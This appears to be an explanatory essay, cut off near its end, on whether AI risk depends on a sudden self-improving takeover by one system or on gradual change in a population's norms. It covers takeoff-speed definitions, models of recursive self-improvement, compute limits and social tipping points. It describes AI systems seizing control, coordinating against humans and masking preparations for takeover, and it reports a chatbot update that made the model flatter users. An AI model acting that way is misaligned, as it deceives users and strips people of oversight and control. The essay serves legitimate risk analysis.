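# Does the speed of change matter for AI risk? Sudden takeover by one system compared with gradual change in a population's norms

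## The question and the two pictures of change

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly the danger would arrive and whether the speed is what makes it dangerous. Some fear that one AI system will improve itself and seize control within days or months. Others expect AI systems to take over human roles one at a time, over years or decades, while societies' habits and values also shift. In 2023 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, recorded a series of conversations about these fears. He pointed out to Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that human values have changed a great deal through history and will keep changing, and asked whether the fear is about the speed of the change or about AI bringing a different kind of change.

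In another of the conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the rate matters, partly because an abrupt replacement would leave people little chance to influence whatever replaced them. Grace seemed to care more about the outcome. She thought it would be bad if the long-term future went mostly to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. The written source for both answers is *Tales from the Drift Wars*, in which the game designer Frank Lantz condensed the recordings into dialogue and asked readers not to take his lines as direct quotations. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson suggested that a blog reader who wanted a transcript could generate one from the video's subtitles.

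Hanson explained why he had started the series in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a May 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A forecasting study had asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction, for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median specialist said 3.9 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four large risks and that AI was the only one on which such a gap remained after long discussion. At least the part about AI was right. The two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured argument, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND.

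After more than a dozen conversations, Hanson concluded that the people who worry most expect AIs to change both "further and faster" than humans would. These are separate expectations, and he asked Grace which one causes the fear. He continued to pursue the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025), a reply to a new book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone.

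Aaronson's answer depends on influence, meaning an actor's power to change the outcome from what it would have been without that actor. Stakeholders are all the people, groups and institutions with an interest in the outcome, such as voters, workers, AI developers and states. A stakeholder can live comfortably and have no influence. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines more capable descendants who allow older minds to "retire peacefully to some margin to live off their investments". Those retired minds would have a large interest in who ran the world, but perhaps no say in it.

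### One system, or a whole population

The single-system picture begins with an AI about as good as human researchers at designing AI. It improves its own design, and each improved version does the same work better. If each round makes the next one easier, the system goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it before anyone can catch up or intervene. Writers on AI call this rise takeoff. The system then takes control, and its goals determine what happens to everyone else. Hanson calls this "foom", slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement, and in the spring of 2023 he reported that it was the AI scenario his Twitter followers feared most.

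The population picture does not require such a system. Writing on Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions hold, then with or without AI, people alive today may well share the world with descendants whose values and behaviour differ sharply from their own.

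The argument depends mostly on the forecast of a fiftyfold rise. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every quarter of a million years, a few centuries ago it doubled every thousand years, and now it doubles about every 15 years. Those figures imply one speed-up of about 250 times and another of about 67, so a further jump of fifty would fit the record, although two jumps are few to extrapolate from.

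When a population changes gradually, both its norms and its values shift. Norms are a group's shared expectations about how its members should behave, such as the expectation that the young defer to the old. Values are what the members care about, such as their family line. Hanson's examples of what has shifted since antiquity include both. A change in a population's values over generations that nobody has chosen is usually called value drift.

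Hanson lists three differences between the two pictures. In the foom story, the descendants come from "metal and math" instead of biology, the change happens much faster, and one AI causes it instead of a whole world. He doubts that the material matters, and he calls the assumed speed implausible. A reader of the post objected that the list left out an important difference, which is that all humans die in the foom story. With that added and the material set aside, the pictures differ in pace, number of actors, continuity and direction all at once.

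Pace is the easiest to put in numbers. Aaronson, as Lantz paraphrases him, thinks people could accept a change of 1 per cent per generation even though it eventually leads somewhere very different. Suppose each generation keeps 99 per cent of what the previous one valued. Half of the original values would be gone after about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. Hanson also considers a world that fits a thousand years of cultural change, at current rates, into a decade. At that hundredfold speed, half would be gone in about 17 years. This calculation is crude because it treats values as a stock that only shrinks, but it keeps the amount of change fixed and varies only the time. At the faster pace, one person would see the whole change within a career, rather than a small part of it in a lifetime.

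The number of actors matters to Hanson because he thinks a single dominant AI is less likely than a whole world of AIs to preserve the property rights of humans who have become obsolete. Continuity concerns whether observers can predict the change from past trends. When a population changes step by step, they can extend the trend, whereas the foom story includes a break after which the old trend is useless for prediction.

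Direction is where values and institutions are heading, whatever the pace. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him fear a system whose goals are trivial from a human point of view, such as an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Hanson expects a population of AIs, built to fill human jobs and sold to human customers, to start out with many human values and drift from there. He also expects values to drift a very long way even without AI, so gradual change in a population may still lead somewhere that no one alive today would like.

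A person who dreads the foom story but can live with the population story has not yet answered Hanson's question, because any of the four differences might explain that reaction.

### Pulling the features apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supplied the vocabulary for separating them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses takeoff a little more broadly than most writers, for the transition from some level of AI more advanced than today's to a much higher and riskier one. He then distinguishes five things that people run together:

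- A fast takeoff covers that distance very rapidly.
- A discontinuous takeoff covers it much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- An intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth in AI capability that AI-driven feedback loops bring about, whether or not any single system improves itself.
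- Recursive self-improvement is one particular system improving itself, then using the improved abilities to do so again.

The foom story has all five. But none of the first three entails the others, and a feedback loop can slow to a stop instead of producing explosive growth. Carlsmith points out that a takeoff can be fast and still continuous with earlier trends, with no actor far ahead of the rest and no feedback loop behind it. One route to speed without feedback is what Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, calls a hardware overhang, in which the world already has far more computing power than the first human-level system needs. Once the software works, its owners can run a great many copies at once.

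Recent AI development has followed roughly this fast, continuous and distributed pattern, although it is not itself a takeoff. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in six years. An observer could have projected this trend early on, though later data suggest that growth is accelerating. No single developer pulled far ahead, either. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model that briefly topped the rankings.

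"One actor" can also mean many AI systems acting together. Carlsmith later wrote an essay on Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other". One reader commented that many takeover stories depend on an unstated assumption that AIs will form a unified coalition against humans. The reader argued that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause. Another reader replied that without a large number of reliably well-behaved AIs, the result might look much the same for humans with or without a coalition. The number of systems therefore does not settle whether control is concentrated, since a million copies acting on one plan belong with the single system and a thousand rival systems with the population.

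Crossing pace with the number of actors gives four cases, of which the usual debate covers two.

| | One system | A population |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | An AI improves itself over days or months and takes control: the foom story | Many people and AI systems, none far ahead, go through a thousand years' worth of cultural change in a decade: Hanson's accelerated future |
| **Slow** | A developer stays a year ahead of its rivals for thirty years, and its AI comes to run the banks, ministries and armies one after another (an invented case) | Foragers turn into farmers over many generations and their values change with their work |

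Carlsmith's definition of concentration includes no condition on speed, so it also covers a single system that takes over slowly, a case that gets little attention. People would have decades to notice, but whether that helped would depend on what they could still do about a supplier that everyone already relied on.

The fast population case is awkward for Aaronson's answer. If abrupt change is bad because people have no chance to influence it, then a thousand years of change in a decade might shut most people out even without a takeover. Some people also see a slow version of the same loss as a serious risk. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who was one of Hanson's guests in 2023, has since argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state little by little, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

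There is little direct evidence about fast change in a population of AIs. In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook drew wide attention because more than a million AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, appeared to be talking to one another there. Security researchers soon found exposed databases and, according to Sarma and colleagues, activity that humans had largely directed.

### Three measures of speed

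"Fast" and "slow" in the table are also ambiguous, because writers on takeoff measure speed in at least three ways, and the same future can be slow on one measure and fast on another.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories reflect how much people could do in the meantime. In a fast takeoff there is hardly time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations that people made beforehand. A slow takeoff gives governments time to try a policy and replace it if it fails. Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) calls a takeoff "hard" if it lasts minutes to days and "soft" if it lasts many months or years. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and soft for Sarma,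 and a reader who takes "soft" to mean Bostrom's "slow" would wrongly expect it to last decades.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Hanson's 15-year doubling time for the present economy corresponds to a little under 5 per cent. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic expansion in history, and it could fit inside Bostrom's moderate band.

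Christiano's test depends on the order of events. In a slow takeoff, less powerful AI has already transformed the economy before the most powerful kind appears, so the world gets several years of unmistakable warning. People who expect a slow takeoff in his sense therefore expect large effects from AI sooner than those who expect a quiet economy followed by a jump. The test does not measure who has influence. If world output doubled in four years while control over it passed to a handful of firms, or humans lost control of it entirely, the takeoff would still count as slow.

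The remaining distinction is between how fast AI systems become more capable and how fast life visibly changes. In a 2017 note, Gopal Sarma writes that takeoff speed refers to the rate of change in the systems' intelligence, and that the comparison with an explosion misleads people into picturing upheaval in the streets. He argues that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, since far more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. He assumes that the designers have given the systems human-compatible goals and that those goals don't change. People who fear a single-system takeover doubt that assumption, and without it the same skill could keep daily life calm on the surface while a system prepared to take control.

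Social change can also lag behind capability for more ordinary reasons. The RAND review led by Sarma, most of which was drafted by language models under human direction and checking, distinguishes between when an AI system can do something, when it is deployed, and when society is transformed. It describes "economic skeptics" who may accept that very capable AI is near but still expect factories, regulators, unions and company habits to delay the economic effects until the 2040s or later. Some AI researchers seem to expect an even longer delay. In a 2023 survey led by Grace, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116.

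Forecasts have since moved earlier, and part of the 69-year gap probably comes from wording, because Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question about a single milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Even if the gap were much smaller, a takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's calendar measure while the economy still looked ordinary. A government that watched only output and employment could then respond only after the takeoff had ended.

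## How a single system could pull ahead within months

For one AI system to take control within months, its developer would have to improve it many times over before rivals or governments could respond. Those improvements would have to come from software, which the developer can run on chips it already owns, because new chips take too long to design and manufacture. The case for a very fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on AI systems that improve AI software.

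### From Good to the 2008 debate

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that self-improvement may not lead to an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence, such as data or computing power. A machine might design a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor might design one only 5 per cent better, and so on until progress almost stops.

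Yudkowsky extended Good's argument in the 2000s and popularised the name "recursive self-improvement". In late 2008 he and Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected most of the progress to come from a few large insights into how intelligence works. If one project found them, its AI could redesign itself and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations spread over an economy. He argued that a single project would make only a few of these and have to buy or copy the rest, so it couldn't get far ahead of its suppliers and competitors. He thought growth could still speed up enormously, but that many firms would share in it.

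More recent work suggests that rapid progress may not require large insights. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that once AI can do AI research, ordinary, incremental software improvements could feed back into research strongly enough to make progress extremely fast. If so, Hanson could be right about how innovation works and still underestimate how quickly one project's AI could improve.

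### How the software feedback loop works

Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research, and they hold the number of chips fixed to see what better software could achieve alone. In their simplest model, the chips initially run one copy of the AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two copies.

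Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two copies need three months to write. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish in six weeks, and later doublings come sooner still if the difficulty keeps rising at that gentler rate. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

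Researchers express this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into the field doubles. Software improvements include gains in quality as well as efficiency. Eth and Davidson count a gain in quality as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

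To double the software level, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one. If research effort is proportional to the software level, the workforce is also twice as large for each doubling as for the one before. Each doubling therefore lasts 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. The table starts with a doubling that takes four months and covers ten doublings, which together multiply the software level by 1,024.

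| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | nearly 5 years | about 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 5 days | about 13 months |

At r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 14 months, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. Eth and Davidson also expect it to fall, because there is a limit to how good an AI a fixed set of chips can run. They see no reason to think the limit lies just above the first AI that can replace human researchers, but nobody knows where it is.

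The starting pace also matters, because every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson use one month as an illustration, because a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings would then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of progress today, including the contribution of new chips and bigger budgets. Even a loop that is slowing down could therefore produce a year of rapid change in systems that can already do AI research without people.

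The model leaves out further chip purchases, which developers would probably make and which would make progress faster than the table implies. It also leaves out factors that would slow progress. For example, a thousand researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so they achieve less than a thousand times as much as one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes this effect in a fuller model, along with the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software.

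Training time is another constraint. If every round of improvement needed a three-month training run, the five-day doubling in the table could not happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that growth can shoot up towards infinity only if the time for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks recent economic models make such growth look easier than it is, and he also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never shoots up in this way. Eth and Davidson argue that training time may be less of a constraint, since better algorithms have made training runs cheaper in the past and could make them shorter in future.

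The model also treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), he therefore separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it.

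### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI. The central value is 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Only the image recognition work closely resembles current AI, and it measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of copies a developer can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

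Eth and Davidson then raise these estimates because the figures omit most gains in quality and the improvements that developers make after training. They think each could plausibly double r, and their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. The adjustments are informal, and for computer chess they determine whether r is above or below 1.

Tadepalli's estimate is closer to the dividing line. He considers efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. The loop needs both to improve, because the tasks that still need people delay everything else if only efficiency rises. Gains in capability alone spread the same chips across more tasks without adding to the workforce.

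For efficiency, he divides annual growth of 0.92 by growth in research staff of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, to get a return of 1.07, which plays the same role as r. For capability, he combines the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths, assuming that research work follows the same pattern as the test tasks. Each doubling of the length AI can handle then automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for humans. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1.

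Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

With a return of 1.07 and a first doubling of four months, the ten doublings in the table would take about 33 months, only slightly less than at r = 1. A loop can therefore pass the threshold for acceleration and still take years. Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The ten doublings would take about 1,200 years at the low end and just under a year at the high end. Historical data on r are still too imprecise to show whether a takeoff would happen within months or not at all.

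### Whether computing power would stop the loop

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. They also need chips for experiments, because most ideas in AI have to be tried before anyone knows whether they work. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million automated researchers might spend their time waiting to use them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily a firm can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and a feedback loop that adds only researchers gradually slows unless ideas are getting easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

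Whitfill and Wu studied how the mix of staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that staff and computing power replace each other easily. They then counted the experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

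The results differ because a unit of computing cost less each year, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size cost more. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think better software would help, because if a more efficient method let someone train a GPT-3-sized system on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because the same method also makes the leading AI systems more powerful, and experiments have to stay near their scale.

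Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and others found that training algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale. If some methods help only in very large training runs, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would eventually be unable to use its own discoveries.

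Whitfill and Wu based their estimates on only 27 observations, however, each covering one firm in one year. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much computing power for research as for training, in every year. They warn that the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the discrepancy is large enough that neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates should be relied on heavily.

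### The evidence from 2026

Recent measurements of AI progress have moved towards the fast view. Tadepalli reports that the doubling time METR found for the length of tasks AI can complete shortens from seven months to 131 days if one counts only from 2023. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours. The best-known measure of the trend may therefore miss a further acceleration or a slowdown.

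Anthropic has begun to measure how far AI has automated its research and development. Its staff sorted the work into 378 categories, rated the automation of each and weighted them by the time people spend on them. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of that research. Anthropic's figure would soon pass half if it kept rising at the same rate, though leading a task under supervision may not be what they mean by substantial automation.

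Anthropic used its own models to produce the index's ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it published totals without the list of tasks. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Anthropic concluded in September that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A firm that spends this much presumably expects a return, but here too, more spending on research does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

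Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to use such reports to test whether the loop could sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They estimate that each further point requires roughly a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms, and that algorithms have improved about in proportion to cumulative research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, an AI that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

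Cunningham and colleagues tested how close the field is to a self-sustaining loop by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and the researchers conclude from this that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself.

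The true average may be well below 9 per cent, because they think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and researchers' time is only one input to research. But the conclusion is still weaker than it sounds. They believe the effect of each point has been growing, and an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

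Their result also conflicts less with Tadepalli's than the headlines suggest. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at 1, and Tadepalli's comparable figure is 1.07. Their conclusions differ mainly because they ask different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much current AI adds to research, while Tadepalli asks where the process would lead if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate. A feedback loop that is too weak today can become strong enough after more automation. In a July note on the project published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors said they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

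Forecasts differ accordingly. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines better software with more chips, would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In a paper of 28 September, 22 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Clark and the 22 researchers are forecasting automation, which, as Good's critics showed, doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

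Cunningham and colleagues think a feedback loop is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. An AI could become extraordinarily good at making algorithms efficient but remain mediocre at judging people or running a factory. Progress might then speed up only until the parts AI can't improve hold it back. A single-system takeover would presumably need broader abilities, although an AI with narrow skills might discover methods that improve its other abilities.

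### Why a fast loop need not stay inside one project

A fast loop can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two identical projects have r = 2 and a first doubling time of four months, and one starts three months before the other. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower has completed only about four, so the leader's software is about 64 times better. At r = 1 the leader would stay about 70 per cent ahead throughout, and at r = 0.7 its lead would have shrunk to a few per cent by its tenth doubling. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has this effect in mind when he writes that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

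The example assumes that the follower has no more chips than the leader and learns nothing from it. A follower with twice the computing power would complete each doubling in half the time. It could start three months late and still finish its ten doublings more than three months before the leader. So who comes out ahead depends on how many chips each has as well as on who automates research first.

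Several organisations are in a position to try building AI that improves itself. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, recently left it to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The article also describes Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own designs first, with computing power from Google. Researchers who change jobs, as Weng did, can also carry knowledge between projects.

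Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about how freely breakthroughs spread between AI developers, and people still do. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects them to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews. His view fits the past few years, when leading developers released similar models within weeks of one another. It may fit less well if AI systems do the research, because fewer people would know the methods and be able to take them to a competitor. A developer that keeps its best models for internal use also gives rivals less to copy.

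A project that seals itself off would preserve its lead but might also slow the feedback loop that makes the lead valuable. Epoch AI's image recognition estimate compares the progress of a whole field with the effort of everyone in it, whereas a single company benefits from all that work while funding a fraction of it. If the company stopped learning from others, or if others stopped publishing, it would have to make more of the small innovations itself, and its own r could fall below 1 even while the industry's stayed above 1.

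The loop may also run partly through the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that make one another more productive and an economy whose higher output pays for further research. The two channels can reinforce each other and together overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Such a loop would be slower than one that needs only software, because factories and customers have to keep up. The leading developer would also depend on more outsiders, including chip designers, manufacturers, customers and investors.

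## How norms change across a population of people or of AI systems

A population can change a great deal without any one project getting ahead of the others. People copy habits and expectations from one another, some habits spread while others die out, and over time the group comes to behave in a way nobody planned. Researchers call this cultural evolution. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that it let humans change much faster than other animals and that it has been the main force behind changes in human values. It is usually slow, which is one reason change across a population seems gentler than a takeover by a single system. But it can also be fast, and AI gives it new ways to speed up.

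### How habits and values spread

Cultural evolution starts with a variant, which is a change in behavior that someone makes on purpose or by accident, such as marrying later than usual, greeting strangers in a new way or no longer teaching a prayer. Other people then copy the variant or ignore it. Children copy their parents, friends and colleagues copy one another, and schools, churches and employers teach the same thing to thousands of people at once. Habits that pass only from parent to child spread slowly, because each step takes a generation, while colleagues can pick up a habit from each other in an afternoon.

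Which variants spread depends on whom people choose to copy. A farmer who imitates the neighbour with the best harvest is copying by payoff, and this spreads practices that visibly work. People also copy by prestige, imitating someone they admire even in habits that had nothing to do with that person's success. Many people do whatever most of those around them do. Such conformity makes it hard for a new variant to get started but helps it take over if it becomes common.

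In Hanson's main example, as Lantz tells it, foragers who became farmers acquired values that suited farming, such as respect for hierarchy and authority. Growing wealth over the past few centuries has eased the pressure to keep those values, so people have partly returned to the older ones. They obey a boss at work but live more like foragers at home, with more art, travel and sexual freedom. Hanson also thinks arguments seldom change values, because people mostly go along with the world as it changes around them.

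Conformity can make change sudden. Suppose that in each round everyone looks at three random people and copies the majority. If a share p of the population has a new habit, the share in the next round is 3p² − 2p³. A habit that 60 per cent of people have spreads to 65 per cent in the next round and eventually takes over, but one that 40 per cent have falls to 35 per cent and eventually dies out.

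Now suppose that some people keep the new habit whatever they see. If they make up 10 per cent of the population, the habit spreads to about 17 per cent and stops there. If they make up 12 per cent, everyone eventually adopts it. The threshold between these outcomes, called a tipping point, is one-ninth of the population in this model, or about 11 per cent. In the 12 per cent case, the habit takes about 20 rounds to reach 36 per cent of the population and only another ten to reach 98 per cent. For the first 20 rounds, an observer would see slow change and have little reason to expect it to speed up.

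### How fast people change

A population's norms can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones grow up with different views. Suppose a sixtieth of adults die each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If support for some norm is 40 points higher among the newcomers than among those who die, average support rises by 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, a shift of 30 points takes 45 years.

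American opinion on same-sex marriage moved more than twice as fast. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023, or about 1.6 points a year. Generational replacement could have produced this change alone only if almost every adult who died had been opposed and almost every new adult had been in favour. With the 40-point gap from the example, replacement would account for about 18 of the 44 points, and people changing their minds for the rest. Using survey data from 1988 to 2006, the sociologist Dawn Baunach similarly attributed about a third of the change to replacement and two-thirds to people changing their minds.

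Even this change was gradual from year to year. But a national average can hide sudden shifts, since families, workplaces and towns may each change quickly at different times.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced sudden shifts in the norms of small groups. They studied a convention, a norm where any of several options works as long as everyone picks the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

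The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of members, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants used the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent of members, and 72 to 100 per cent of the other participants switched. For one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

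Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. In their model it is lower when people remember only a few past interactions and higher when they remember many. Their participants also had no reason to care which name won, whereas people may feel strongly about a real norm. When the researchers added a bias towards the established convention to the model, a committed minority could still overturn the convention and had to be only slightly larger. But that result comes from a simulation, and we can infer little from ten small groups playing for money about how large a minority would have to be to change a norm about marriage or religion.

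In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out that data on past episodes of sudden change do not reveal which models can predict the next one. It is also hard to know whether people still privately agree with a norm, since each person may have stopped believing in it but still obey because everyone else does. Values can then drift for decades while behaviour stays the same, until a small push changes the behaviour almost at once. The same economists had more success in the laboratory. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), they could use measurable features of a group to predict where it would tip. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to measure those features before the change began.

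### When every copy changes at once

All copies of an AI model run on the same set of numbers, which training has adjusted. By replacing those numbers, a developer can change the behaviour of every copy it runs, which isn't possible with a population of people.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

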